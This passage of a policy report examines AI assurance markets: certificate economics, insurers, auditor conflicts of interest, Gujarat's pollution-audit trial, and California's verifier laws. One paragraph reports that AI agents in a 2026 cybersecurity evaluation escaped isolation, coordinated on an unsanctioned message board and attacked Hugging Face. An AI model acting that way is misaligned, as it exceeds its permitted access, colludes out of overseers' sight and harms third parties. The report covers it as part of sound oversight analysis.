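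*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple and colleagues, proposes a more ambitious use of proof. Above some level of risk or capability, developers would have to show with high confidence that their systems are safe. The proposed approach has three parts: a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings; a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects; and a verifier, which produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification if the world model is right. The guarantee can be probabilistic, such as an upper limit on the chance of harm. Engineers may not need to prove anything about a huge network if it only proposes plans and a checker verifies each plan before anyone carries it out.

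Cost used to be a strong objection, because specialists could spend years proving one modest program correct. In 2026, AI models can write long proofs in languages such as Lean, and a computer can check each step. The bank does not have to trust the model that wrote the proof or the vendor that ran the model, because an auditor can rerun the checker. The vendor could also produce a new proof whenever it changed the gateway, so the assurance would not go out of date as a certificate does.

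Even when proofs take little effort to produce, an auditor still has to read the specification. This matters more when an AI system writes both the specification and the proof, because the easiest way to finish a proof is to weaken the claim being proved. The auditor would also need to check for assumptions added during the process.

The world model is harder to get right. Hawkins illustrates his method with an insulin pump, and one hazard he lists is low blood sugar. Engineers could specify a safe minimum and prove that the pump's software never lets blood sugar drop below it, using equations for how insulin and food change blood sugar as the world model. The proof would cover every patient the equations describe, but if they omit exercise, it would not cover a patient who goes for a long run after a dose. Engineers would have to test the equations on real patients, where small samples and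 rare cases would again be a problem. Hawkins also lists infection as a hazard, which no proof about the dosing software would address.

For M, the world model would have to predict what novices do with its text, and the specification would have to define serious help exactly. Nobody can write either, so making proofs easier to produce would not establish the top claim in M's safety case. Proof is more useful to the bank, because a proof about the gateway could establish one claim in the vendor's safety case, that the agent cannot get around the identity check. The bank would still need a test to find out how many impostors pass that check.

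## Who asks for assurance, and why

Someone has to pay to test how many impostors pass the bank's identity check. The vendor will pay if a good result brings in customers, and the bank will pay if it expects the test to save more than it costs. But many checks on AI systems would mainly protect people who neither buy nor sell the systems, and it is less clear who will pay for those checks.

### Lemons and signals

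*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) showed how good products can disappear from a market when buyers can't judge quality. "Lemons" are bad used cars, but the argument also applies to AI agents.

Suppose half of all vendors sell sound agents and half sell leaky ones. A sound agent is worth £100,000 a year to a bank and costs its vendor £80,000 to supply. A leaky agent is worth £40,000 and costs £30,000. A bank that can't tell them apart will pay no more than the average value, £70,000. At that price, vendors of sound agents each lose £10,000 a year, so they leave the market. The banks then realise that only leaky agents remain, and pay £40,000. No sound agents are sold, even though a bank and a vendor would both have gained from a sale at £90,000.

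A certificate might make a sale possible when the buyer cannot tell whether a vendor's system leaks information. Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) considers employers who cannot see how able their applicants are. A degree can convince an employer even if the course taught nothing useful, provided that less able people find it harder to get. Likewise, a certificate has to be harder to get for vendors whose systems leak than for those whose systems are sound.

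If a certificate raises the price of an agent from £40,000 to £100,000, it is worth £60,000 a year to a leaky vendor. If it costs every vendor £5,000, all the leaky vendors will buy it, the banks will go back to paying £70,000, and the sound vendors will leave again. Suppose instead that a sound vendor can get the certificate for £10,000, but a leaky one would have to spend £65,000 to get its agent through the tests. The leaky vendors won't bother, and a certified agent can sell for £100,000.

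Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, expressed the condition in terms of probability. A certificate should raise a buyer's confidence only if trustworthy sellers are more likely to hold it than untrustworthy ones. With 100 sound and 100 leaky vendors, a bank could face any of these situations:

| Certificate | Sound vendors that hold it | Leaky vendors that hold it | Chance that a certified vendor is sound |
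|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap for everybody | 80 | 80 | 50% |
| Expensive for leaky vendors | 80 | 20 | 80% |
| Most attractive to leaky vendors | 60 | 90 | 40% |

Before checking for a certificate, the bank knows that a vendor has a 50% chance of being sound. The cheap certificate leaves that chance at 50%, so it tells the bank nothing about the vendor. The certificate that mostly attracts leaky vendors lowers the chance below 50%, which gives the bank a reason to buy from another vendor.

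On this reasoning, ISO/IEC 42001 certification is probably a weak signal about leaks, because a vendor with a leaky agent can write policies and hold management reviews about as cheaply as any other vendor. The bank might learn more from a guarantee. If a sound agent leaks once a year and a leaky one leaks ten times, a promise to pay £10,000 per leak costs the sound agent's vendor £10,000 a year and the leaky agent's vendor £100,000. The guarantee works only if the bank finds out about the leaks and the vendor has the money to pay.

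### The TRUSTe privacy seal

Edelman tested the theory on TRUSTe, an organisation that sold privacy seals to websites, including Microsoft's and eBay's. He used data from SiteAdvisor, a firm whose software signed up to websites with single-use email addresses, counted the junk mail that followed, and scanned downloads for spyware. Among roughly half a million popular sites, 5.4% of those with the TRUSTe seal (50 out of 924) were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of those without it. Sites with the seal were still more likely to be untrustworthy when he compared only sites with downloads or sign-up forms, which have more ways to fail.

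TRUSTe relied mainly on what websites told it about their own practices. It received 3,416 complaints from January 2003 onwards and concluded that none required a member to change anything. The share of its members that SiteAdvisor later rated untrustworthy rose from 0% of 28 in January 1998 to 3.4% of 1,554 in January 2006.

Edelman suggests that a worthless seal can survive because some people are slow to learn to ignore it, or never do. As a result, the good reputation of its early members can attract worse members for years.

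TRUSTe (2006) disputed the study, replying that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every successful one had to make changes first. Both claims could be true without contradicting Edelman, since a certifier can improve every applicant and still attract worse applicants than average. A better objection is that SiteAdvisor looked for spam and spyware, which TRUSTe's rules did not restrict, so many of the 50 sites may have done everything they had promised. Edelman also sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. Even so, visitors who took the seal as a general sign of honesty were mistaken.

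BBBOnLine, a rival seal programme, examined applicants in more detail. Only three of its 287 sites in the sample were untrustworthy, compared with about seven expected at the rate for uncertified sites. This is encouraging, but the numbers are so small that the difference could be luck. Strictness also didn't make BBBOnLine a commercial success. It had a backlog of applications, issued only 631 certificates and eventually closed to newcomers.

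### Hygiene grades in Los Angeles

Restaurants with poor hygiene in Los Angeles County have less choice about what they show their customers. Public inspectors had been scoring kitchens for years before 1998, but few diners saw the scores. In January of that year, the county began issuing hygiene grades on cards for restaurants to display in their windows, and most of its cities made display compulsory within the year.

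In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), Jin and Leslie found that a restaurant's revenue did not respond to its hygiene score before grade cards were introduced. Afterwards, restaurants with an A earned about 5% more than those with a B. Inspection scores also rose by about 5%. Because this could have reflected either cleaner kitchens or more lenient inspectors, Jin and Leslie looked at hospital admissions for food-borne illness and found that the cards had reduced them by 20%.

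Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) showed in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* that the 20% figure does not hold up. The largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had hit Southern California before the cards arrived, and illness was falling across the region as the outbreak faded. Ho and colleagues applied the original method to southern counties that had not changed their grading and found almost the same "effect".

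In a reply with the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) maintained that admissions fell markedly in Los Angeles compared with central and northern California. They accepted that the difference from the rest of southern California was insignificant, and suggested that the cards might have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties too. The outbreak is a better explanation, because admissions in Los Angeles had been falling since about 1994, four years before the cards were introduced.

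Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue, which still stand. But the hospital data were the main reason to think that inspectors had not simply become more lenient. There is still good evidence that customers respond to a simple, public grade, but much weaker evidence that the grade made anybody safer. Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world have adopted restaurant grading since the original study, and people cited the illness finding in 61% of the policy debates that Ho and colleagues identified.

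### Buyers, investors and developers

*Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), from Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), is the closest thing to a survey of demand for AI assurance. It draws on an economic analysis, a survey of 1,347 business leaders and 30 interviews. Most companies that use assurance want to protect their reputation. Demand is strongest in industries that are sensitive to risk and already used to being checked, such as financial services and pharmaceuticals.

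In the survey, 94% of business leaders were familiar with performance testing, 62% with bias audits and only 35% with red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. These figures don't measure demand, but companies are unlikely to order a service they have never heard of. Only 44% felt comfortable demonstrating that their AI systems complied with existing British rules, which suggests that many could use outside help.

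Governments could create demand for assurance through their own purchases, as CAISI's work for American federal agencies may do. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) proposes that AISI help set requirements for firms that assure AI in critical infrastructure. The UK Accreditation Service (UKAS) would accredit the firms that met them, giving public bodies a list of approved suppliers.

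The proposal would give AISI a role that doesn't depend on developers' goodwill. In September 2026, the White House asked developers to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them, and AISI regained access only after 17 days. But ministers would have to widen AISI's remit, and a list of suppliers creates demand only if departments must buy from it.

Evidence about investors is thin. *One year on* (2026), by the technology trade association techUK, describes investors who require assurance evidence before investing and procurement teams that write AI governance into contracts, but it gives no figures.

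Developers also ask for assurance, usually to have something to show customers. Some will have excellent products that buyers can't distinguish from bad ones, and others will want a badge because they have little else to offer. Buyers can't tell which kind a developer is from its decision to volunteer, as TRUSTe's history shows.

### Britain's assurance market and the 2025 roadmap

Britain's 524 suppliers of AI assurance employed about 12,600 people in 2024 and contributed about £1.01 billion in gross value added (the value of what they produced minus what they spent on supplies). Only 84 were specialists, and these contributed £360 million. Another 225 were AI developers, and the rest were firms with wider businesses or companies that check the AI they use. Much of what suppliers sell is advice, training and software, so the £1.01 billion is far more than customers spend on independent conclusions.

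In 2024 the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) projected that the AI assurance market would reach £6.53 billion by 2035 if it kept growing at its recent rate. A year later, DSIT's roadmap raised the 2035 projection to £18.8 billion if barriers to AI adoption were removed. Reaching that figure would take growth of about 30% a year for 11 years. Cavanaugh and Camilleri give a figure close to £18.8 billion for 2030.

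The roadmap names four obstacles. One is quality, which is Akerlof's problem again, since customers cannot tell good assurance from bad. No UKAS-accredited organisation issued any of the existing certificates of competence in AI assurance, and the department cites a report suggesting that up to 38% of AI governance tools may use measures that could cause harm. The second is a shortage of skills, because an assessor may need to understand machine learning, law and technical standards. The third is access to information, because companies want to protect trade secrets or don't know what an assessor needs to see. The fourth is innovation, because assessors need new methods as AI improves but have few places to develop them with AI developers.

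To raise quality, the department considered certifying or registering individual professionals, certifying the methods that assurance firms use, and accrediting the firms. It decided to start with the professionals because it thought that there were too few technical standards for accreditation to achieve much yet, and that certifying methods could suggest a consensus that did not exist. Certification can also be slow. Approval under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of computer products, took six months to a year on average, and many firms opted out because of the cost. Starting with professionals did not rule out the other options, since UKAS was already piloting accreditation for bodies that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001.

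A professional qualification is the kind of signal that Spence studied, and it will help if incompetent auditors find the examination hard to pass. But it is evidence only about the auditor, and a well-qualified auditor who has three days and no access to the logs will still produce a weak report.

Progress since then has been slow. In January 2026 the government put £10.5 million into a Centre for AI Measurement at the National Physical Laboratory (Horton, 2026, *NPL to lead new Centre for AI Measurement*). The consortium that is supposed to build the profession started work in June, nine months after the roadmap, for an initial term of one year. BCS, the professional body for computing, leads it. BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI* lists the consortium's tasks as a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework and a map of the information that assessors need.

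All three tasks were still under way in September, according to techUK. Under the roadmap, an £11 million innovation fund was also due to open in spring 2026, but the programme for techUK's 28 September meeting still included a discussion of what the fund should prioritise "as it opens for applications".

### Losses that fall on other people

A bank that uses an AI agent has good reason to pay for tests of whether the agent leaks account details or pays refunds to the wrong person. If it leaks account details, the bank has to compensate customers and may lose them. If it pays a refund to the wrong person, the bank loses the money. Better auditors will help a bank that already wants an audit for these reasons.

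If the language model inside the bank's agent could also help a criminal shut down a hospital's computers, patients would suffer, but the agent would still answer calls as well as before. The bank therefore has no commercial reason to pay for a test of that danger, and a vendor that paid for one would have to charge more than its competitors.

An audit can be worth far more to the public than to the developer. Suppose an audit costs £400,000 and reduces the yearly chance of a serious incident from 1% to 0.5%. The incident would cost the public £1 billion and the developer £20 million in lost business. The audit is then worth £5 million a year to the public (0.5% of £1 billion) but only £100,000 to the developer. A developer that looks only at its own accounts won't buy it.

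Better information would solve Akerlof's problem but not this one, because the person an AI system harms may not be the one who chose it. A diner who sees a C hygiene grade in a restaurant window is the person who might get food poisoning, and can eat somewhere else. A job applicant rejected by a biased hiring tool did not choose the tool and will probably never see its certificate. The employer chose it, but may not notice anything wrong as long as enough good candidates get through.

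Concern for reputation narrows the gap, since a company can suffer when its product hurts strangers. But this works only if people notice the harm and can trace it to the company. If someone uses a model to attack a hospital, for example, people might never find out which model it was. DSIT also found that the public worries about a limited range of risks, so companies cannot clearly tell from consumers' choices which risks matter.

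The case for legal intervention starts with the hospital's patients, who have no contract with the developer and nothing to bargain with. If a court could make the developer pay the full £1 billion, the audit would be worth over £5 million a year to the developer, which would then buy it. However, the patients would have to prove that the model contributed to the attack, and the developer cannot pay more than it has. If it had only £50 million, the threat of bankruptcy would make the audit worth £250,000 to it, which is less than the audit's price.

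A legislature can avoid both difficulties by requiring the audit, as Illinois does. The developer then has a reason to buy an audit, but not necessarily to buy a good one. If the law accepts any certificate, a developer may choose the cheapest, and the public will learn as little from it as the banks did from the £5,000 certificate.

### Whether insurers can supply the demand

Some people who dislike detailed regulation would rather leave the choice of checks to insurers, who lose money if they choose badly. Suppose an insurer expects to pay £200,000 a year in claims for an agent without a certificate and £120,000 for one with a certificate. It can offer certified customers a discount of up to £80,000, which is enough to make a £50,000 audit worth buying. If the certificate were worthless, certified customers would claim as much as everybody else and the insurer would lose money on every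 discount. Insurers therefore have a much stronger reason to investigate a certificate than someone who sees a seal on a website.

Older insurance policies often covered AI without mentioning it. A cyber policy, for example, could pay for a data breach whether or not an AI system had caused it. According to the law firm Fenwick, insurers are now stating explicitly whether they cover AI, and they exclude it more often than they include it.

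In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. (This is not the ISO that sets international standards.) According to Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, the definition covers any trained system that can create content, including text, images and code.

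Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reports that more insurers have been asking state regulators to let them use AI exclusions. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that by August there were 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions in force and no state-approved product to replace the lost cover. That figure doesn't show how many businesses have lost cover. In July, a lawyer told Carrier Management (2026) that nobody yet knew how broad insurers would make their exclusions, though she expected them to spread rapidly.

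Many insurance policies still do not mention AI, so a customer and an insurer can end up arguing over coverage after a loss (Rosanes, 2026, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*). Broad AI exclusions could also create "real confusion and uncertainty", according to John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

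A few companies, including AIUC, which owns the AIUC-1 standard, see an opportunity in the gap. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) describes Harbor, a San Francisco start-up that raised $10 million to monitor every AI agent a customer runs, block harmful actions and insure the remaining risk with its own money. Harbor should learn more from watching the agents every day than it would from an annual certificate. techUK says that insurers already consider assurance when they decide what to cover, but again gives no figures. The exclusions are much better documented than any discount for certified systems.

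Insurers have reasons to hesitate to cover AI agents. They set prices from past claims, but there are few for AI agents, and those become a poor guide when a vendor changes an agent's model. Thousands of customers may also rely on the same model, so one flaw could produce thousands of claims in the same week. Insurers can absorb a few unrelated losses a year much more easily than that many at once.

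Exclusions could still increase demand for assurance, because a bank that loses its cover for leaks has to bear the losses itself and may spend more on preventing them. This wouldn't help the hospital's patients. A liability policy pays what the policyholder legally owes to others, so if the developer owes the patients nothing, its insurer has no reason to insist on a test. Insurance can help turn legal liability into demand for checks, but it cannot replace the liability. One of the new American exclusions, CG 40 47, removes cover for bodily injury and property damage arising from generative AI, the losses most likely to fall on people who never bought the system.

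## Who pays and checks the verifiers

Liability, insurance or a legal duty can give a developer a reason to buy an audit, but the developer will usually still choose and pay the auditor, so an auditor who reports problems may lose the client. The best evidence of how much this conflict of interest matters, and of what a regulator can do about it, comes from a market for pollution audits in western India.

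### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat requires its more polluting factories to hire an outside auditor, who measures their air and water pollution and reports to the state regulator. The regulator must approve auditors, but traditionally each factory chose its own and negotiated the fee.

Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year trial of a different arrangement, which they ran with the regulator. They took 473 factories and put 233 of them, chosen at random, under new rules:

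- The organisers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid every auditor a fixed fee.
- Engineers repeated a random fifth of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with the engineers'.

The other 240 factories kept the old system. Their auditors reported that 7% of them exceeded the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust), but 59% actually did. Many of the reported readings fell just under the limit, as if the auditors had chosen numbers that would pass.

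The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement came from the incentives rather than from finding more honest auditors. Pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between factories. Most of the fall came from the worst polluters, which faced the greatest risk of action by the regulator.

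The trial tested the new rules as a package, so it cannot show whether random assignment would have worked without the re-checks, or whether the re-checks would have worked without the central fund. A government that copies only the cheapest part has no evidence from the trial that it will get the same result.

### From 473 factories to a few developers

Central payment would be the easiest part of the Gujarat system to copy for frontier AI. A handful of rich companies could pay into a fund in proportion to their size, and the fund could pay the verifiers. Setting a fixed fee would be harder than in Gujarat, because AI developers may need very different tests from one another, whereas factories need much the same measurements.

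Random assignment would also work with only a few verifiers. If three are qualified, each has a one-in-three chance of getting the next job whatever it wrote in its last report, so it gains nothing by being lenient. But some may have to drop out because they have advised the developer or recently employed its staff, and if two do, the third gets the job by default.

Re-checks are somewhat less effective in a small market. Gujarat's auditors took so many readings that the cluster just below the limit was obvious. If five developers each had one audit a year, the five conclusions would be too few to show a pattern, and re-checking a random fifth of them would mean only one re-check a year. A regulator of frontier AI would do better to repeat part of every audit, which would be practical with so few.

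Disagreements would also be harder to interpret, because honest teams can get different scores on the same test, as the American and Singaporean institutes did. A regulator that punished every difference would sometimes punish verifiers for their choice of software. To interpret a difference, it would need the verifier's code and transcripts, and a preserved copy of the exact version the verifier tested.

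The two markets differ most in access and enforcement. A pollution auditor can put a probe in a chimney, but an AI verifier can examine only the versions and records that the developer provides, unless a law grants wider access. Gujarat's regulator could close a factory. If nobody can act on an AI audit, a more truthful report may not change the developer's behaviour.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and the other in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single faulty sensor indicated that the aircraft was climbing too steeply.

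The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the aircraft, but Boeing employees did much of the work on the agency's behalf. US law lets the FAA delegate checks to a manufacturer's own engineers, partly because it could never employ enough specialists to examine every component itself. About 1,500 people worked in Boeing's certification unit, where they represented the FAA but were paid by Boeing. An FAA office with just over 40 staff oversaw them.

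A US House committee that investigated the crashes cited a 2016 internal Boeing survey in its 2020 report. Among respondents doing this delegated work, 39% said they had felt undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Boeing had also made MCAS more powerful during development and extended it to low-speed flight. The FAA officials who decided what pilots had to learn did not know about the extension and agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

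Paying the engineers from a central fund might have eased the pressure on them, but the FAA still would not have known about the change to MCAS. The regulator had handed over so much of the work that it no longer knew which parts to check. AI developers also change their systems after the first safety assessment, and a verifier that relies on the developer's description could easily miss a late change.

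Congress kept delegation but tightened it in a December 2020 law. The law requires the FAA to approve each employee who acts on its behalf and bars manufacturers from interfering with these employees. The FAA must also examine the most critical design features itself before it can delegate further work on them.

### How AI verifiers get money and access

METR, a Californian non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, relies mainly on donations and says it takes no funding from frontier labs. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, also started with philanthropic grants. Commercial testers, such as the contractor Booz Allen, charge their clients.

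A verifier funded by donations doesn't have to worry about losing a paying client, but it still needs the developer's permission to access an unreleased model. When Apollo tested OpenAI's o1 in 2024, it could not read the model's full reasoning. METR got better access to GPT-5 in 2025. However, it disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report before publication, so readers cannot know what the staff would have refused to approve.

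In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. METR investigated the attack in the largest outside inquiry so far, and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack.

The investigators used about $400,000 in credits for an AI model that helped them. Stan (2026), in *California is deciding who may verify AI*, reports that OpenAI provided the credits free and that the model belonged to the same family as the attackers. METR's statement that it takes no funding from the labs can still be true, since OpenAI gave it a service and no cash. But the gift was worth about as much as Brundage and colleagues estimate an entire basic audit costs. A non-profit that had to raise the money elsewhere might have read far fewer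 of the agents' records.

A related model might also share the agents' blind spots or rate their behaviour too leniently. METR's findings were embarrassing for OpenAI, which is some evidence that neither the gift nor the model softened them much. If OpenAI had allowed it, a second team could have settled the question by analysing the same records with another company's model.

Critics have focused on the investigators' personal connections. Some have attacked METR staff for their ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many of its members fear an AI catastrophe. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that one of the lead investigators is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. METR says he joined after the investigation ended. An Anthropic employee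 also left to join METR.

A verifier who fears catastrophe might exaggerate a danger, while one with friends or a spouse at the company might play it down. These suspicions don't show that a particular finding is wrong, and better rules on payment wouldn't remove them. Having an independent team repeat the work would help in both cases, because the team could find an error whatever its cause.

AI companies and safety officials reply that the research community has always been small and that people from the leading labs are well suited to evaluating their models. They are right, and barring everyone with ties to the labs would exclude many of the best testers. The proposed alternatives are not obviously more independent. Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese labs review one another's models, which would give each reviewer a commercial reason to find fault. A White House official told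 Curi that the frontier companies should first agree on what they want, but that would let them choose the arrangements for their own testing.

### California's two laws

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's two laws on verifiers on 9 September 2026. One creates a voluntary mark of quality, and the other creates a compulsory register.

Under SB 813, the voluntary law, the state's Government Operations Agency must set criteria by 1 January 2028 for designating independent verification organisations (IVOs). Applicants will have to show their qualifications and describe the metrics and methods they plan to use. The agency must also write procedures for suspending an IVO over problems such as conflicts of interest, false statements in audit reports or cybersecurity lapses.

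The final text, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, puts few limits on payment. An IVO may charge the company it assesses reasonable market rates, as long as neither the payment nor its size depends on the result. This rules out a bonus for a clean report, but a developer can still give next year's work to another IVO, which was the problem in Gujarat.

Developers do not have to hire an IVO. Each IVO must send the agency and the legislature a yearly report on its methods, funding and governance, but the law does not require anyone to repeat its tests. An early version of the bill would have given certified developers a defence in lawsuits over injuries. Under the final law, an audit to a recognised standard is relevant evidence in such a case but not conclusive. This change gives developers less reason to get an audit or to look for a lenient one.

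AB 1405 is stricter about who may carry out audits. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or carry out a "covered AI audit" in California without registering. The term means an audit of the controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law, so a laboratory that only measures how often a chatbot leaks information may not have to register. To register, an auditor supplies business details, a description of its services, any accreditations and its standard procedure, but the state does not assess the auditor's skill first.

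CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) sets out the rules for registered auditors. An auditor may not examine its own work or assign anyone to an audit who, within the past 12 months, worked for the audited company in a job with material responsibility for the subject of the audit. The individuals doing the audit may not seek a job with the company during the audit. They may do so as soon as it ends, because legislators removed an earlier provision that barred auditors from accepting such a job for 12 months afterwards.

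Under these rules, a former Anthropic employee could audit OpenAI immediately but might have to wait a year to audit Anthropic. An investigator whose spouse sat on the developer's board would probably have to withdraw, because the law also covers any other relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair independence.

The most useful provision for readers may be the requirement that the auditor's report describe the limits of the work, including any material gaps in the evidence or access the auditor received. For example, an auditor who could not read a model's full reasoning would have to say so if that was a material gap. However, the auditor gives this report to the company, and AB 1405 does not require either of them to publish it.

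Enforcement depends largely on complaints. Anyone can report misconduct through the agency's website, and the agency may investigate, remove the auditor from the register and refer the case to the Attorney General. Auditors must keep their evidence for ten years and may not punish employees who report them. Licensed accountants satisfy the rules on independence and reporting if they follow their profession's standards, and the California Board of Accountancy investigates complaints against them.

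The agency estimated that an earlier version of the law would cost $5 million to $10 million a year to run, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025). The law lets the agency recover reasonable costs through registration fees. If 50 registered auditors split a $5 million annual cost equally, each would owe $100,000 a year, which a large accounting firm could easily afford but which might put a small specialist out of business.

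### Virginia, Washington and the clearinghouse

As introduced, Virginia's HB 797 would have let the state's information technology agency license IVOs, according to VPAP's *HB797* (2026). The version that became law in April 2026 only directs a legislative commission to study the feasibility and cost of such a framework. The commission's report was due by 1 November. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* expects a licensing bill in early 2027 if the study goes as its supporters hope.

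Fathom, an organisation that promotes the IVO model, welcomed the Virginia law and was also the official source of California's SB 813 (California Office of Senate Floor Analyses, *SB 813*, 2026). The spread of similar bills therefore partly reflects one group's campaign, which makes it weaker evidence of independent agreement. A discussion draft that members of the US House released in June 2026 would also require IVOs to be licensed.

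The proposal closest to the Gujarat trial comes from the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026). A federal clearinghouse would accredit auditing firms, collect fees from AI companies and assign an auditor to each audit, so the companies would no longer choose their own auditors. The proposal would also address a complaint about the White House's September accord, which asks for outside auditors without saying who qualifies.

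The clearinghouse's weakest feature is its opt-in fee. Factories in the Gujarat trial could not opt out of its rules when they disliked the auditor, but a developer that expects a bad result could decline to join the clearinghouse. A large federal customer could discourage this by buying only from members.

The proposal also rests on the Federation of American Scientists' argument that private auditors should do more of the work because recent Supreme Court decisions have reduced the independence and expertise of federal agencies. But the clearinghouse that assigns the auditors would operate under direct government oversight, so an administration that wanted to protect a favoured company could put pressure on it.

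Accreditation through existing bodies would avoid building a new institution. Britain has UKAS, a non-profit that the government appointed as its sole national accreditation body. Each EU country also has a single body, and these may not compete with each other, which stops certifiers from shopping for a lenient accreditor. In the United States, several accreditation bodies compete. Accreditors usually charge the certifiers they assess and let clients choose their own certifier, so the conflict of interest seen in Gujarat would remain. TÜV Rheinland had official status but did not discover what PIP was putting in its implants.

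| Arrangement | Who chooses the verifier | Who pays it | Who checks its work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat trial | A lottery | A central fund | Engineers, who repeat a fifth of the readings |
| SB 813 | The developer | The developer | The state agency, which can suspend an IVO |
| AB 1405 | The audited company | The audited company | The state agency or accountancy board, mostly after complaints |
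| Proposed clearinghouse | The clearinghouse | AI companies that opt in, through a pooled fee | The clearinghouse |
| Accreditation | Usually the client | Usually the client | The accreditor, at intervals |
| Public tester | The government | Taxpayers | Ministers and legislators, who may lack the skill |

### Which checks a state should run itself

A government can also employ the testers. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) examines when governments do this in nine high-risk fields, most of them in the United States. It splits each audit into three steps: developing the method, collecting the evidence and judging the evidence. In aviation, public bodies are heavily involved in all three. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and a public body checks the auditors.

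Public involvement was greatest in "critical" fields, which Stein and colleagues define by four factors: harm to outsiders, uncertainty about the risks, the cost of verifying a company's claims, and the sensitivity of the information an auditor sees. It was also greater where a few companies dominated the market, because a small public staff can examine a few companies but not thousands.

Who should check an AI system depends on the kind of check. Public testers, or experts they appoint, should run tests that need access to a model's internals or that could reveal how to build a weapon. Private firms, overseen by a public body, can run standard benchmarks and audit a developer's governance and much of its security. This division makes sense because few governments would want to give the secrets behind AISI's tests to a private firm hired by the developer.

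The study describes who checks what but doesn't measure which arrangements work. Aviation formally had extensive public involvement, and the 737 MAX still crashed. The scores for AI are also very uncertain. Each score averages the four factors with others, such as market concentration and public concern, on a scale from 1 to 3. Accounting gets 1.43 and cybersecurity at nuclear plants gets 2.66, while advanced AI could get anywhere from 1.7 to 2.86. People applying the method correctly could therefore place AI near accounting if they think the dangers are modest, or above nuclear plant cybersecurity if they fear a catastrophe.

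Stein and colleagues estimate that a country the size of the United States would need hundreds of public auditors for AI. They scaled other regulators' staff to the AI industry's revenue, which they put at $25 billion a year. Scaling aviation's 1,800 staff gives 600 to 900 auditors, and scaling the 1,200 who deal with medical devices gives 100 to 200. They call the estimate rough. One weakness is that the method would double the staff if the industry's revenue doubled, even if the same five companies were releasing the same number of models.

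Developers don't choose or pay public testers, but public testers answer to politicians. In September, AISI lost its access to new models at the White House's request. A donor-funded or commercial verifier might have kept its access. The European Union has reduced this risk a little by appointing 60 independent experts in June 2026 to a scientific panel that supports the AI Office, so the office doesn't rely only on officials for technical advice.

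### Shopping for lenient verifiers

If several private verifiers compete, a developer can ask each how it would run the audit and hire the most accommodating. Banks did something similar before the 2008 financial crisis, when they could take a mortgage-backed security to several credit-rating agencies and pay for the rating they liked. Of the mortgage securities that Moody's rated AAA in 2006, 83% later lost that rating, according to the official American inquiry into the crisis. The agencies already had government recognition, much as California's IVOs will.

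Supporters of private verification answer that the state can withdraw a lenient verifier's licence. Verifiers may also be strict to protect their reputations. The Transparency Coalition cites Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books and collapsed as a result. But the firm's reputation had not prevented the fraud, and investors learned how weak the audits were only when Enron failed.

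The threat of losing a licence works if it outweighs the reward for leniency. Suppose a verifier makes a profit of $200,000 a year from each developer it audits, and will lose a particular client unless it overlooks a fault. The regulator re-checks a fifth of all audits and finds 80% of the faults when it does, so the chance of discovery is 16%. If discovery costs the verifier its licence and a year's profit from all its clients, the sums are:

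| Clients | Profit at stake | Expected loss, one audit in five re-checked | Expected loss, every audit re-checked | Gain from leniency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $2 million | $320,000 | $1.6 million | $200,000 |
| 2 | $400,000 | $64,000 | $320,000 | $200,000 |

If the regulator re-checks only a fifth of a verifier's work, a verifier with ten clients still has good reason to be strict, but one with two clients does not. A specialist in frontier models may never have more than a few clients. Assigning verifiers to clients at random could let the regulator manage with fewer re-checks, because a verifier that cannot keep a client by pleasing it gains nothing from leniency.

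A regulator must also be willing to use its power to remove firms. If only three firms can test a frontier model and one writes a careless report, the regulator might prefer to issue a warning, because removing that firm would leave only two. Removal from California's register also does not prevent a firm from working in other states.

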